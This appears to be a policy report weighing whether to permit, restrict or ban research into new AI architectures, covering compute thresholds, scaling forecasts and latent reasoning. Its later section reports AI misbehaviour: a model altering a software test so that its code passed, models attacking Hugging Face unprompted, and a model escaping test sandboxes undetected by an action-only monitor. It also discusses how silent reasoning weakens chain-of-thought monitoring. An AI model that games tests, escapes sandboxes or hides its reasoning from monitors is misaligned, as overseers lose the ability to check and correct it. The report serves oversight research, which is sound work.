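# Whether to permit, restrict or ban research into new AI architectures

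## What is a new AI paradigm, and what can a regulator decide about it?

An AI paradigm is a general way of building AI systems, including the model's design, the training method and the way developers use computing power. Today's leading systems, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly belong to one paradigm, in which developers train a type of model called a transformer on very large amounts of text and other data. Some researchers are looking for a successor that would make systems much more capable than refining current methods would. A government can leave that research alone, attach conditions to it or ban it, and AI policy specialists disagree sharply about which it should do.

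### Architecture, training and compute

These models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The architecture is the design of the network, meaning what parts it has and how information passes between them. Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the model's output on an example with the output the developer wanted, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. A training run is this whole process from start to finish.

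The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main phases of training. Pre-training gives the model a broad base from huge and varied data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers, and usually needs less computing power.

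Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI. The word can mean the total number of arithmetic operations in a job (counted in FLOP) or the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, while nobody can measure a model's capability (what it can do, as measured by tests or tasks) before the model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a threshold works only if advanced models need large groups of chips that governments can monitor and no model that can be trained below the threshold is dangerous. A new paradigm could cause either condition to fail.

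### Two changes in how AI gained capability

Before 2017, the best translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one position at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so engineers could not spread the work on a single sentence across a chip's many processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. It uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word should count in interpreting every other word, for all positions at once. The smaller of the paper's two main models trained for 12 hours on eight chips. It beat the best earlier English-to-German system, a combination of several models, with less than a twentieth of the operations used to train that system.

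The transformer's translation scores turned out to matter less than its ability to make good use of many chips in parallel. This let developers get better models by building bigger ones and training them on more data, which was the main source of progress for years.

The second change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a large language model (LLM). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 competition exam for strong American school mathematicians, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. It attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which taught o1 to write out a long chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Accuracy rose as OpenAI put more compute into the reinforcement learning and as the model ran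 for longer on each problem, so developers could now improve performance at the time of use as well as during training.

Barnett seems right to place OpenAI's training method somewhere on a spectrum between routine algorithmic progress (methods that reach the same capability with less compute) and a new paradigm. One could also fairly say that it was not a new paradigm, since OpenAI did not announce a replacement for the transformer.

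DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is closer to a routine improvement than to a new paradigm. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that its full training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that performed no better took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if the figures are roughly right, a handful of refinements, such as doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, contributed to an elevenfold reduction in chip-hours. This makes it hard for a regulator to restrict new paradigms while leaving ordinary improvements alone, because enough ordinary improvements can add up to the same effect.

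Four candidates for the next large change drew attention in 2026:

- Latent reasoning moves a model's working out of written text and into its internal numbers, as in a small model from the company Pathway that, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August, solved almost 30% of a set of visual puzzles at about an eleventh of the cost of a slightly more accurate OpenAI model.
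- Continual learning would let a model go on changing its own parameters after release, whereas current language models, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out, are largely static.
- Much more compute-efficient training would get the same capability from far fewer operations, perhaps by learning from limited experience as people do, which is the hope of several researchers whom the news site Transformer profiled in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.
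- Automated AI research hands the search for better methods to AI systems, so it is less a rival design than a faster way of finding one.

### Five stages at which a rule could apply

A line of research can pass through five stages. Somebody has an idea and perhaps publishes it, then tries it in a small experiment. If it looks promising, a developer uses it in a large training run. The developer's own staff work with the resulting model, and eventually it becomes available to the public. A regulator can apply a rule at any of these stages, but this is easier at some than at others.

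A regulator cannot inspect an idea. Even the If Anyone Builds It website's case for a ban, *Why a research ban?*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. A regulator can see what researchers publish, but US law strongly protects publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that courts would presume a scheme for classifying AI research unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect rules on the release of models to be more likely to survive a court challenge.

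Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), catalogued 36 methods used in pre-training two leading open models. About half could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. The transformer experiments used roughly a hundredth of that capacity. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they rearranged the same mathematics to run faster, though testing them could require a lot of hardware for a short time. The figures come from published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests at scale. Even so, Scher, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), knows of no method that could reliably find every set of chips as small as eight H100s.

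Large training runs are much harder to hide. Scher notes that many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier with a new method has to try it on far more chips. Those chips are mostly in a limited number of big data centres, and a regulator can ask what is running on them.

A developer's internal use of a model is harder to regulate than the training that precedes it, so regulation does not get steadily easier from one stage to the next. Barnett points out in the 2026 paper that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Outsiders also know little about the systems that AI companies keep to themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

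Public release is the easiest stage to regulate, because a known company offers an identifiable product that officials can test or order off the market. Much existing governance concentrates on the finished model and on checks before release, according to Goemans and colleagues. Rules at this stage can still be ineffective. If a developer lets people download a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A rule that applies only at release would also miss a system that its developer uses to do AI research and may never need to sell.

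### The range of decisions

A government has roughly six options for any of these stages. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, with an invented example of each.

| Decision | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Permit | A company trains a latent-reasoning model under the same laws as any other software project. |
| Permit with conditions | The company may train that model if outside testers examine it before staff put it to work. |
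| Withhold public funding | A national science agency stops awarding grants for continual learning, while private firms carry on. |
| Limit publication or scale | A laboratory may test a more efficient training method but may not publish it, or must stay within a budget such as the 10²¹ FLOP a month that Barnett uses as an illustration. |
| Impose a moratorium | For two years, or until a reliable safety test exists, nobody may release a model that changes its own parameters. |
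| Ban | Nobody may build an AI system that carries out AI research without human direction. |

The order is approximate. A permanent secrecy rule could hurt a research group more than a six-month moratorium, and a cap on scale is a kind of condition. Withholding public money may have very little effect where private companies pay for most of the work.

Conditions can be specific to one line of research. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can read a model's chain of thought and step in if it shows a worrying intention. Latent reasoning would leave less to read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has therefore proposed that companies publish a policy on architectures that allow more latent reasoning, and that they submit to regular third-party reviews, perhaps every six months. A legislature could require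 both by law.

At the severe end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would set up an office to classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could go ahead under monitoring, while each country would have to prevent prohibited research within its borders.

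A government can also combine decisions across stages. In the plan Barnett sets out, states would ban training above a compute threshold and restrict research that raises general capabilities, but people could keep using existing models. A proposal to "ban" a new architecture is therefore incomplete until it names the activity it would stop, because a law that forbids a company to sell latent-reasoning models is very different from one that forbids a doctoral student to experiment with them.

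### The timing dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology, which Chesterman (2023) applies to AI. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that controlling it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

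The transformer shows how little evidence a regulator might have. An official who read the 2017 paper would have learned that a new design translated German and French better and took less computation to train. Those results didn't point to any danger, and a restriction would have held back every later use of the method. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that markets usually supply too little innovation already, and that overly strong rules worsen the shortage and reduce experimentation. Early rules can also target the wrong systems. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the European Union's AI Act first wrote mainly for deployed systems, and had to add provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute when the field shifted towards them.

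Supporters of a ban draw the opposite lesson from the same paper. If Anyone Builds It treats the transformer as proof that a single publication can start a revolution, and warns that another one might make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware. Restrictions would then have to reach into ordinary homes and would fail sooner. Barnett says the arrival of a new paradigm would be almost impossible to reverse and that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. The irreversibility is hard to dispute, since nobody can make the world forget a published method, but the case for acting early is less secure. If nobody knows where the point of no return lies, nobody knows which lines of research lead to it either, and restricting every line that might would stop a good deal of harmless work.

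AI also fits Collingridge's picture imperfectly, because he thought early control was feasible, and governments can barely see the early stages of AI research. The large training run looks like the best compromise, because by then small experiments have produced some evidence and the chips are visible, but there are no finished weights to copy. This works only if new methods still need large runs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale are diminishing and that near-frontier capability may become available to people with little compute, in which case governments might have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs directly. A sufficiently efficient new paradigm would bring that about sooner, and developers could take it from first test to finished model without using enough chips for a regulator to notice.

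## Can anyone tell early that an architecture will add capability?

A rule about architectures "expected to add capability" needs a forecast before the large training run, because afterwards the model already exists. The usual method is to train small versions of a new design, measure how quickly they improve with more compute, and extend the trend to sizes nobody has trained yet. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, describes this practice as ubiquitous but not always reliable. The method has a mixed record for whole new architectures.

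### Scaling curves and compute-equivalent gain

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. A scaling curve shows how the loss falls as training compute rises. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses this formula:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is the compute and L₀ is the part of the loss that no training can remove, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A and α from models they have already trained. The exponent α matters most for a forecast, because it determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

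Researchers compare two designs by measuring how much less compute the new one needs to reach the same performance. If the old design needs 10²⁵ operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. A developer who switches can match the old performance with a quarter of the compute, or use the full 10²⁵ operations and reach a performance that would have taken the old design about 4 × 10²⁵.

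The second half of that sentence assumes that the gain is the same at both sizes. This is true if α is the same for both designs, and one small test is then enough to measure the gain. If the new design has a larger α, the gain keeps growing with compute, and a figure like "4" means little without the size at which it was measured.

A regulator could also forecast a system's loss perfectly and still not know what the finished system would be able to do. *Meek Models* fits an S-shaped curve to scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, so scores barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

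### The biggest improvements help most at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

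They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent design before 2017, at a range of sizes and compared the curves. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which means that halving the removable loss takes roughly 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and 31,000 times more with an LSTM. The transformer's gain therefore grew with performance, from 7.9 at a modest level to 29 at a better one. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gave a gain of about 77.

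At 2023 levels of compute, the extended curves give a total gain over the LSTM of a factor of 3,360. An early form of the transformer accounts for a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted adds a factor of 2.6.

The size of these totals is uncertain, though the direction of the result seems much more secure. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating a curve about a hundred-thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues report that if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The totals might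 also change if someone found a better way to tune large LSTMs, which few people have tried to do.

If the direction is right, small experiments can badly understate the gain from a new design. An official who tested the transformer at the smallest of these scales would have underestimated its gain about tenfold for 2017, and by more for each later year. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than existing ones in a small test but better in a large one, so no small test would identify them.

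Reasoning training, the reward-based method behind OpenAI's o1, may be an example of this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that the model must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reward. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system.

### How fast do methods improve anyway?

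"Adds capability" also needs a baseline, because methods improve every year without any new architecture. Researchers express the rate as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60, and the main estimates are these:

- Ho and colleagues put it at 3, from a statistical model of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They counted pre-training only.
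- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that puts scores from many tests on one scale, has a main estimate of 6. Its other methods gave 10 and 20.
- Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got 16 or about 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how he averaged. His own expectation was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.
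- Ho's essay offers a personal best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls. Matching a model is easier than being the first to build one, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A regulator can use a rate that includes this kind of copying to judge how fast a capability will spread, but it is much less useful for judging how fast the frontier will advance.

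The data are also thin. Scher drew a separate trend line for each level of capability, and the yearly rates ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. A commenter objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable. Scher replied that he put little weight on any exact figure but that most results were well above 3, and the commenter agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up.

Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so if developers adopt it once and then train ever larger models, the growing advantage looks like a series of new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the transformer and the 2022 correction,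 total less than a factor of ten, which would be about 30% a year.

This disagreement affects any rule, because the same design could count as a leap or a routine improvement depending on whose estimate the regulator adopts. A new architecture with a fourfold gain would be worth about fifteen months of ordinary progress if the yearly rate is threefold, but only about four months if it is sixtyfold.

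### How small tests go wrong

Small tests can also overstate how well a design will work at large scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one changed with scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

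Small-scale comparisons can also miss real differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch to compare transformers with three kinds of linear model, which keep a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. In an earlier round, at the scale universities can usually afford (1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), most differences between carefully tuned designs were not measurable. They became measurable at 1 to 2 trillion tokens, where training one 8-billion-parameter model costs about $100,000.

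Even then, the standard tests missed a serious weakness. The linear models matched or beat the transformers in average score across 13 benchmarks, but could not reliably find a birth year stated in a 500-token passage.

Allen-Zhu had already seen several of the differences in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, by training them on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. Those runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less. This is encouraging, but Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and some of the architectures that did well on them. A regulator would want to see the same tasks predict how well someone else's architecture turns out.

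Lourie and colleagues are also optimistic. They argue that small experiments are seen as unreliable mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling curve, but with 256 the curve correctly predicted results at about ten times the size.

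Lourie and colleagues then tried the method on a real dispute about where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before each main step instead of after it. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with just a handful of billion-parameter training runs.

However, the researchers knew the answer in advance, and the curves alone didn't show which design was better. Under one reasonable fit, but not another, the losing design would overtake the winner at sizes larger than those tested. They chose by looking at the whole pattern, including how hard each version was to tune. This is sensible research practice, but it would be awkward to defend in court as the basis for a ban.

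### The designs that were going to replace the transformer

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Most proposed replacements for the transformer try to avoid this. The Performer approximated attention with less computation, and other designs replaced attention with convolutions, which mix only neighbouring tokens. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, concludes that the plain transformer scaled better than these, though some alternatives did better at particular sizes. Gwern, a writer who catalogues such attempts, found that by mid-2023 none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches.

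MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, is the most useful case for a regulator because it had a strong incentive to forecast correctly. It built a large model, MiniMax-Text-01, that combined linear attention with ordinary full attention. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* recounts that small hybrids had done just as well as full-attention models on the leading benchmarks, but the larger hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The company devised a new test for that weakness and improved the design until it seemed to pass, but could not tell whether the test would remain reliable at a still larger scale. It returned to full attention for a later model, M2.

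MiniMax also tried a version in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* calls the evidence against the alternatives definitive. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reads it as more mixed. The two versions tied on texts of 32,000 tokens, and the windowed one did better on some practical tasks, but on one test with 128,000 tokens it scored 72 and the other version scored 90. By May 2026, MiniMax was promoting another form of attention that uses less compute, for M3.

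No rival had replaced the transformer by late 2026. Nineteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave it a 98% chance of still leading on 1 January 2027. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bets that a new architecture could improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The failure of rivals so far doesn't refute him, since the LSTM's rivals also failed to replace it until 2017.

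Ideas that do work tend to be added to the transformer, so a regulator who watched only for a replacement would miss them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a twofold gain to this. Forethought cites later papers that put the gain at sevenfold or twentyfold and found that it grows with scale. Allen-Zhu notes that two very large open models have recently added short convolutions, which are closely related to a component he had studied in small models.

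### A screening test with invented numbers

Suppose that 1 in 50 promising designs goes on to deliver a large gain at scale. A regulator has a small-scale test that flags 80% of the designs that will deliver and 10% of those that won't. Nobody has measured the real rates, partly because companies rarely publish their failures. For 1,000 designs, the results would be:

| | Will deliver | Will not deliver | Total |
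|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A flagged design has a 16 in 114 chance, or about 14%, of adding capability. The chance is this low because failures so outnumber successes that even a 10% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. A test that caught every success would raise the chance only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 45%. The chance would also be roughly 45% if the false alarm rate stayed at 10% but 1 design in 10 added capability.

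A ban on every flagged design would therefore stop about six failures for each success, and still let 4 of the 20 successes through. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that little is lost by stopping a design that would not have added capability. But such a design may still be cheaper to run or better with long documents, and researchers learn from designs that disappoint. Not every design that adds capability is dangerous, so the chance that a flagged design would do serious harm is lower than 14%. That chance could still justify a ban if the harm were catastrophic, but the forecast would add fairly little to a case that rested on the size of the harm.

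A ban might not delay the idea for long either. Forethought argues that improvements that depend on scale become more obvious as compute grows, so much so that even a badly built transformer would plainly beat an LSTM on 2026 hardware. Blocking a design while it has only been tested at small scale delays it less if everyone's experiments are getting bigger.

The same 14% hit rate is much less of a problem for a duty to report, because the 98 false alarms create only some paperwork and the regulator can ask for a second, larger test before doing anything more drastic. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a design flagged by both would have about a 57% chance of delivering. Two small tests would not be independent, though, because both would miss a design whose advantage appears only at scale. A government could afford one 8-billion-parameter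 run for each of the 114 flagged designs, which at Allen-Zhu's price would cost about $11 million, or two to three times that with the tuning he considers necessary.

The developer would probably run the first test, which is another reason to keep the immediate penalty light. Lourie and colleagues showed that poor tuning of a small model can completely hide a scaling curve, so a company that feared a ban could avoid a flag by putting little effort into tuning. It has less reason to do so if a flag only means a report. No flag would prompt a report on the 4 missed designs, so the duty would also need a trigger that doesn't depend on a forecast, such as the size of the training run, although any fixed threshold gradually becomes less effective as methods improve.

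## Which new architectures would weaken existing safeguards?

A design that adds a little capability but defeats oversight may be a bigger problem for a regulator than one that adds a lot but leaves existing checks intact. Developers depend heavily on reading what a model writes while it works and on testing it before release. Latent reasoning threatens the first check, while continual learning and several cheap ways of making a finished model more capable threaten the second.

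### What developers lose when a model reasons silently

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers to produce one token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts a modern frontier model at around 100 layers, which isn't enough calculation for a hard problem. Since 2024, models have done more calculation by writing an intermediate result in their chain of thought and feeding it back through the layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working for a difficult maths problem.

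Developers had models write out their reasoning to make them more capable, and the benefit for safety was mostly luck. If a plan takes ten passes through the layers, the model has to write down nine intermediate results, which a person or another program can read. Monitorability is how well people or programs can tell what a model is doing by observing its reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes observing a system's actions and outputs in its definition.

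Reading models' chains of thought has already proved useful. Delaney and colleagues describe a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Chains of thought can also help explain an incident afterwards. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, 2026).

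The milder form of latent reasoning is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, which passes data through some of its layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten describes a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times before layer 4. That makes eight layers of processing, so for oversight purposes the model resembles an ordinary eight-layer model.

In the strong form, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back to its first layer without producing any text. It could in principle continue until it had finished the whole problem. People often call this "neuralese". Olson's *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* traces the word to a 2017 study of two AI agents that communicated in their own numerical representations. Each intermediate thought is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers are only beginning to learn how to interpret.

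A rule about oversight should depend on how much a model can work out before it has to write something readable, not on whether the model is recurrent. A ban on recurrence would cover a shallow model that loops twice but not an ordinary model with a thousand layers, even though the second could do far more calculation without writing any of it down.

### Does any leading model use latent reasoning?

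OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably uses a mild form of recurrence. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which it was about to release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintentional.

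Public evidence had not settled the matter by December. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treats the architectural change as a fact, but draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, writes that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer. The Turkish site Mynet, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. None of these sources suggests that a leading model uses the strong form.

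If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the week of the news, guesses that Astra loops three or four times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was less reassured, because the model might have a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up.

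There are reasons to doubt that anyone would raise the number of loops very high. Every extra loop uses compute that could have gone to more written reasoning, and Astral Codex Ten notes that models learn to reason partly from human writing, which contains no examples of long silent loops. The September essay reports that one research model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops, while the largest published looped model, with 20 billion, uses two. The essay's author got this survey from an AI model and had not read most of the papers, so I would not base a forecast on it.

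AISI's tests show a large change in what models can do without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

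Looping might explain that jump. The September essay cites experiments in which giving a model 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the problems it could solve without writing anything down. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could solve problems about six times as long, which is close to what AISI measured. The match could easily be a coincidence. The essay presents the 1.3 figure as uncertain, looping probably helps less than adding real layers, and Pachocki was comparing Astra with GPT-4, not with the model just before it.

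OpenAI's research suggests that chain-of-thought monitoring can also weaken for reasons other than architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but so does better text prediction in pre-training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons, none of which is a change of architecture. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But draganover also finds a strong link between how well a base model predicts text and how much it can do without writing out its reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish this relationship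 for its own models.

Monitoring only a model's actions is also becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) succeeded without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to take part in 64% of runs. A restriction on latent reasoning could therefore slow the loss of oversight, but would be unlikely to stop it.

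### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up in cost or performance by keeping a system monitorable. Delaney and colleagues see a coordination problem here. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each one may fear that a rival will drop it and sell a cheaper model. They set out three ways to coordinate, and which of them is necessary depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society:

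- Companies could make a voluntary agreement. This is most plausible if the tax is small, and an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might turn down a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible.
- A government could act within its own borders, for example by requiring readable reasoning in the most advanced models or by refusing to buy models without it.
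- Several governments could make an international agreement, which would matter most if the tax were so large that companies would otherwise move their research abroad.

Nobody knows how large the tax would be for the strong form of latent reasoning, but it looks modest for mild looping. One commenter on the September essay reads the paper on the largest published looped model as showing a speed gain of about 30%. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, the slowest estimate, that gain equals only about three months of progress. A regulator who considered only the capability gain would probably approve such a design.

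The tax can also be longer reasoning. The Russian business site Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more compute, which is a serious expense for a company that handles millions of requests.

If the reports about Astra are right, the voluntary approach has already worked poorly in an easy case. The gain from looping appears to be small, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitoring. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write that paper. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the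 AI industry." Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. But OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, so the norm may have had some effect.

A binding rule is risky if it doesn't last. If governments kept all large models readable for five years and the agreement then collapsed, developers would have far more compute than they do today and could put it into the newly permitted designs all at once. Capability might then jump more suddenly than it would have with gradual adoption. An agreement could still be a good idea, but the extra years would need to be spent finding other ways to monitor models.

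Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps that would be worth taking whatever the size of the tax. Developers should improve their tests of monitorability and publish the results when they release a model. Governments should build the means to verify compliance before they need them. Outside researchers should work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the current ones don't last.

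### Disclosing how much reasoning a design can hide

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would give regulators a measure called opaque serial depth, which Redwood takes from Google DeepMind. It is roughly the number of calculations a model can perform one after another before the result has to pass through something readable. Looping and adding ordinary layers both increase it, so it accounts for added layers, which a rule about recurrence would miss.

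Redwood wants companies to report how this depth varies across all their general-purpose models, including unreleased prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It argues that a company can abandon a poorly monitorable architecture more easily early in its development, and that public understanding needs to keep up with the research. Companies would also report what share of their research compute and staff goes into such designs, and whether their AI agents exchange information in a form people can't read.

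An outside body would verify the reports, but it might not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report concerns to the verifier. Developers could state the depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would reveal less about the design. Pachocki's "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is roughly this kind of disclosure, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified it, and GPT-4's depth is secret.

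If a company can change the number of loops, a regulator would want to know both the model's usual depth and its maximum depth, because the first is a poor guide to the second. It is also hard to say how much depth is too much. The September essay quotes one proposed definition under which a model still reasons mainly in text as long as it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without producing any. A single pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400, so a model of that size could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of AISI thinks a depth limit has to be very low to achieve much. Redwood's alternative is to measure what a model can do without writing and check whether a new method raises this unusually fast compared with the model's overall capability. That seems closer to what a regulator wants to know, although it requires a trained model to test.

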